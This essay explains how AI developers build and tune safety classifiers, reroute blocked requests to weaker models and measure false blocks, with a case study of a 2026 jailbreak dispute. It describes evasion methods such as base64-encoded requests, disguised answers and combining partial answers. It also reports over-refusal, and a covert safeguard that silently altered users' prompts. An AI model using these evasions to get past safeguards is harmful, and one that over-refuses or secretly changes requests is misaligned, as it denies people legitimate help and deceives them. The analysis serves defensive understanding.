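Vetting models today are usually classifiers, smaller models that developers train to recognise particular kinds of dangerous text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. The developers first write a constitution, a list of harmful and acceptable kinds of content. Language models use it to generate many example requests and answers. The developers then train the classifiers on these examples, altered versions of them and a large stock of harmless text. If the rules are too strict, or a new threat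 appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. A request in base64 might get past the first classifier, but the second can still block the answer. If the user asks for a disguised answer to fool the second, the first can block the request. Because the second doesn't wait for the finished text, users avoid the delay that GOV.UK Chat's users experience. Together, the classifiers raised the share of requests refused in Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7 per cent.

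*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that needs less compute. It judges each answer together with the conversation before it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The system also uses linear probes, which add very little compute because they calculate a weighted sum of numbers the main model has already produced while processing the text.

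Suppose the light check costs 1 unit per exchange, the expensive one costs 100, and 2 per cent of exchanges go on to the second. The average cost is then

1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units,

compared with 100 for giving everything the expensive check. These numbers are invented, but Perez and Sharma report that their complete system costs a fortieth as much as their baseline classifier. The light check can also be very sensitive, because a false alarm at that stage costs some computing but doesn't cause a refusal. However, the expensive check can't correct anything that the light one misses.

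The new system refused 0.05 per cent of requests in real traffic, or one in 2,000. Most of the refused requests may still be legitimate. If one request in 20,000 were dangerous and the classifiers caught every one, nine out of ten blocked requests would be legitimate. Even so, the system would lose far fewer legitimate requests than strict proxy prompts, which would fail the roughly 16 per cent of ChatGPT messages that contain the user's own text. This comparison favours the classifiers because they screen for only a few very serious dangers, and a developer who wanted to forbid more would have to block more requests.

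Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the system, and no attack got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Attacks may still work on one or two of the questions, and because filters have theoretical limits, no amount of testing can rule out an attack that works on all eight.

Developers also have to decide how cautiously to block requests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, had a much larger "safety margin" than any earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers are meant to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them reaches only something in this margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Better classifiers would therefore reduce these false blocks only if Anthropic also narrowed the margin.

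### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A user whose request is too risky for one model can still get an answer from another. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's software sends it to a less capable Claude model and tells the user. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Opus 4.8 takes over cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 5 takes over biology. OpenAI introduced a similar system in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. When a request looked like a cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's software sent it to the older GPT-5.2.

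A proxy-prompt system replaces the user's request *p* with a pre-approved prompt *T*(*p*) and returns the model's answer to that prompt, *M*(*T*(*p*)). Rerouting sends the original request to a different model and returns its answer, *M*′(*p*). If a user asked for a funeral poem about Anton, a ferryman who never learned to swim, a proxy-prompt system would return a poem about somebody else's grandmother. Rerouting would still return a poem about Anton even if a classifier wrongly flagged the request, though the poem might be less good.

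Rerouting adds much security only if the second model can do less damage than the first. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Opus 5 is less capable in biology and can't give a malicious user as much help.

Because false alarms inconvenience the user less under this arrangement, developers may be tempted to accept far more of them. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic gives two reasons. First, dangerous and beneficial research can look alike, as when scientists developing the blood pressure drug captopril isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Second, narrowing the classifier before launch would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

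*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the models' safety documentation, defends this choice by arguing that someone whose requests go to Opus about 5 per cent of the time should compare this with using Opus all the time, since Anthropic wouldn't have released the stronger model without safeguards. This is a good argument for people who occasionally ask about biology, but it would have done little to satisfy a biologist who paid Fable's higher price and got Opus for most of their work.

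A rerouted task can still fail. In two tests that Anthropic published, one of computer use and one of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that was closer to the forum's birthday cake. Willison (2026) quotes documentation about limiting Claude's effectiveness when someone asks for help with building frontier language models. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, the methods could include "prompt modification" without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Details of the modification aren't public, so it may have been milder than replacing the whole request, but the model would still have answered something other than what the user typed.

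Anthropic stopped hiding the safeguard after users complained. In a statement quoted by LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, it said invisible safeguards can be more narrowly targeted, with very few false positives, but called them "the wrong tradeoff". A visible safeguard is easier to get around, so the classifier has to catch more harmless requests to remain effective. Anthropic accepted more false blocks to be honest with users. Proxy prompts don't depend on secrecy, so being open about them wouldn't lead to more false blocks.

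### Partial answers and published policies

In 2025 OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a training method that focuses more on whether the model's answer is safe than on whether the request is. Earlier training often taught models to either answer fully or refuse. The new method rewards helpful answers but penalises any unsafe content, so the model can leave out a dangerous detail and provide the rest.

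Leaving out only the harmful details suits fiction well. If a novelist asks for a scene in which a chemist poisons a rival, the model can describe the chemist's nerves, the dinner and the rival's growing suspicion without naming a dose, whereas a filter has to accept or reject the whole request. But what the model leaves out still depends on the user's words, so a good enough jailbreak may change it. A user could also combine several partial answers, as with mosaic prompts.

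OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both treat needless refusal as a problem. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to assume good intentions unless something suggests otherwise. It allows some sensitive material in creative work that it prohibits elsewhere, but forbids sexual content involving minors in every context.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is separate from the company's rules for its classifiers. It lists refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, and refusing to engage with fiction, as faults. When someone asks for a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude has to weigh the creative work's value against the chance that someone will misuse the information.

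The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might send a particular message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. A simple version of this can be written as a formula. If answering a legitimate user does an amount of good *B*, answering a malicious one does an amount of harm *H*, and a share *m* of the senders are malicious, then answering does more good than harm when

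(1 − *m*)*B* > *mH*, or *m* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

The model should refuse a request whose harm is a million times its benefit even if only about one sender in a million is malicious, and answer one whose harm is a tenth of its benefit even if nine in ten are. A model that followed this rule would write a limerick about dynamite, which does almost no harm whoever asks. However, nobody can precisely measure the benefit, the harm and the share of malicious senders for a real request, and a published policy doesn't prove that the model follows it. Safety training can also make the model's writing blander even when it causes no refusals.

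### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

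The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the vulnerabilities it had seen as minor and already known. It objected that if the whole industry had to recall models over one narrow jailbreak, all new releases of frontier models would essentially stop. It repeated that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. After further tests, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration.

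Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read the researchers' paper because Anthropic asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests". She argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the repairs. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she said the company wasn't paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026).

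More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their support is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

Part of the government's account came from unnamed officials who spoke to Axios. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, they complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for a clearinghouse that a recent executive order called for, and accused the company of knowing that a jailbreak could occur. So the dispute was about procedure and trust as well as the bypass. Anthropic had also made its own position awkward. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that the company had spent months warning about what these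 models could do and now had to argue that existing models had similar abilities.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

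If Moussouris was right about the prompts, the settlement led to more false blocks for ordinary programmers and very little added security for the public. She continued to object after the relaunch, writing that "trigger-happy guardrails" block defenders and waste computing power. With Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic began to let users look for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits. This change allowed much of what had led to the shutdown in June, less than three months earlier.

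Proxy prompts could have avoided this dispute only by making the model useless for the work. A developer can approve a prompt about software security in advance, but the work also requires the user's code, which no one has vetted.

The dispute also showed that nobody had agreed on how to measure the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has proposed a framework, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

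- How far does the jailbreak take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Going by Anthropic's account of the evidence, the June jailbreak would score low on the first question. The forum's claim of "100% safe" does not allow for such distinctions, because a single minor jailbreak is enough to disprove it.

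### Who is asking, and what they can do with the answer

Moussouris's complaint fits an argument OpenAI made three months earlier. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the filters commonly recommended for agents, which sort incoming text into malicious and ordinary, don't usually catch fully developed attacks. For such a filter, recognising a malicious input becomes as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

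OpenAI's point about hostile text in emails and web pages is even clearer for users' requests. If a defender and an attacker type the same words, a classifier that has only the words to go on must treat them alike. If 1 per cent of the people who send a certain request are malicious, allowing it is wrong for that 1 per cent and blocking it is wrong for the other 99 per cent. Training cannot improve on this unless the classifier gets more information.

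OpenAI recommends limiting the damage that a successful attack can do. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer knows that some customers will lie, so it uses other software to cap the refunds. ChatGPT has a safeguard that checks whether the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, the safeguard asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

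These limits hardly affect creative work, because they don't restrict what a user may ask for. But they help much less against jailbreaks. If the text itself is dangerous, the attacker has it as soon as the assistant replies, and asking the attacker to confirm would be pointless.

Developers can instead address jailbreaks by finding out more about the user. Anthropic does this with Fable and Mythos, which *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities in this field.

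Checking users takes time, excludes people who can't show a professional need, and fails if an attacker steals an approved user's account. Anthropic's trouble with nationality in June also shows that a company may know little about its users. Somebody writing a thriller about hackers would probably not qualify for Mythos. They could still ask Fable for a chapter and get one from Opus if a classifier flagged the request, which is a smaller loss than having no chapter.

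A company can also restrict the task and check the user less. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. Claude Security scans code for vulnerabilities, monitors changes and tracks whether the problems get fixed. This is somewhat like an approved prompt with a slot for the customer's code. It doesn't guarantee what the code contains, but it gives the customer much less freedom than an open chat box.

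### False blocks in current assistants

A general assistant can turn away a harmless request because the model itself refuses or because a classifier blocks it. Anthropic's models themselves now seem to refuse fairly few harmless requests. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" in areas such as its usage policy and users' wellbeing. Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable replies to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

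Claude Opus 5.5 shows a similar pattern. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 22 September, it "rarely over-refused benign requests", but its answers to single harmful requests were slightly less safe than those of Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances. This may be a small example of the familiar trade-off between refusing less and answering safely, although two models aren't enough to show that fewer refusals caused the less safe answers. The tests also didn't focus on creative writing.

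The classifiers are more restrictive. Anthropic has temporarily given Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin while the company works on false positives, so users can see more blocks even though the model itself rarely refuses. For Fable, Anthropic has mostly published changes in how often the safeguards intervene.

| When in 2026 | What changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| July, Fable 5 relaunch | New classifier for the bypass in Amazon's report | More harmless coding requests flagged |
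| August, Fable 5 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer switches to another model for biology |
| September, Fable 5.1 | New cybersecurity safeguards, finding vulnerabilities allowed | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the programming tool |
| November, Fable 5.2 | Updated safeguards | About 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 (60% in cybersecurity, 40% in biology) |

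If the reductions can be multiplied, cybersecurity blocks have fallen to about 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4) of their level on Fable 5 before the September change, and biology blocks to about 9 per cent (0.15 × 0.6) of their level at launch. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the changes in different products. Some of the improvement also came from changing the rules, since letting people look for vulnerabilities reduces the number of blocks even if the classifier is no better at recognising an attacker. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's own assessment is that the latest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones.

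The reductions don't measure how many harmless requests the classifiers still catch. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* uses a figure of about 5 per cent for the share of requests in which the classifiers intervened at launch. If that figure is right and the reductions apply to all interventions, the share would now be below 1 per cent. Most of the people affected are probably programmers and biologists, and many of them still get an answer from a weaker model.
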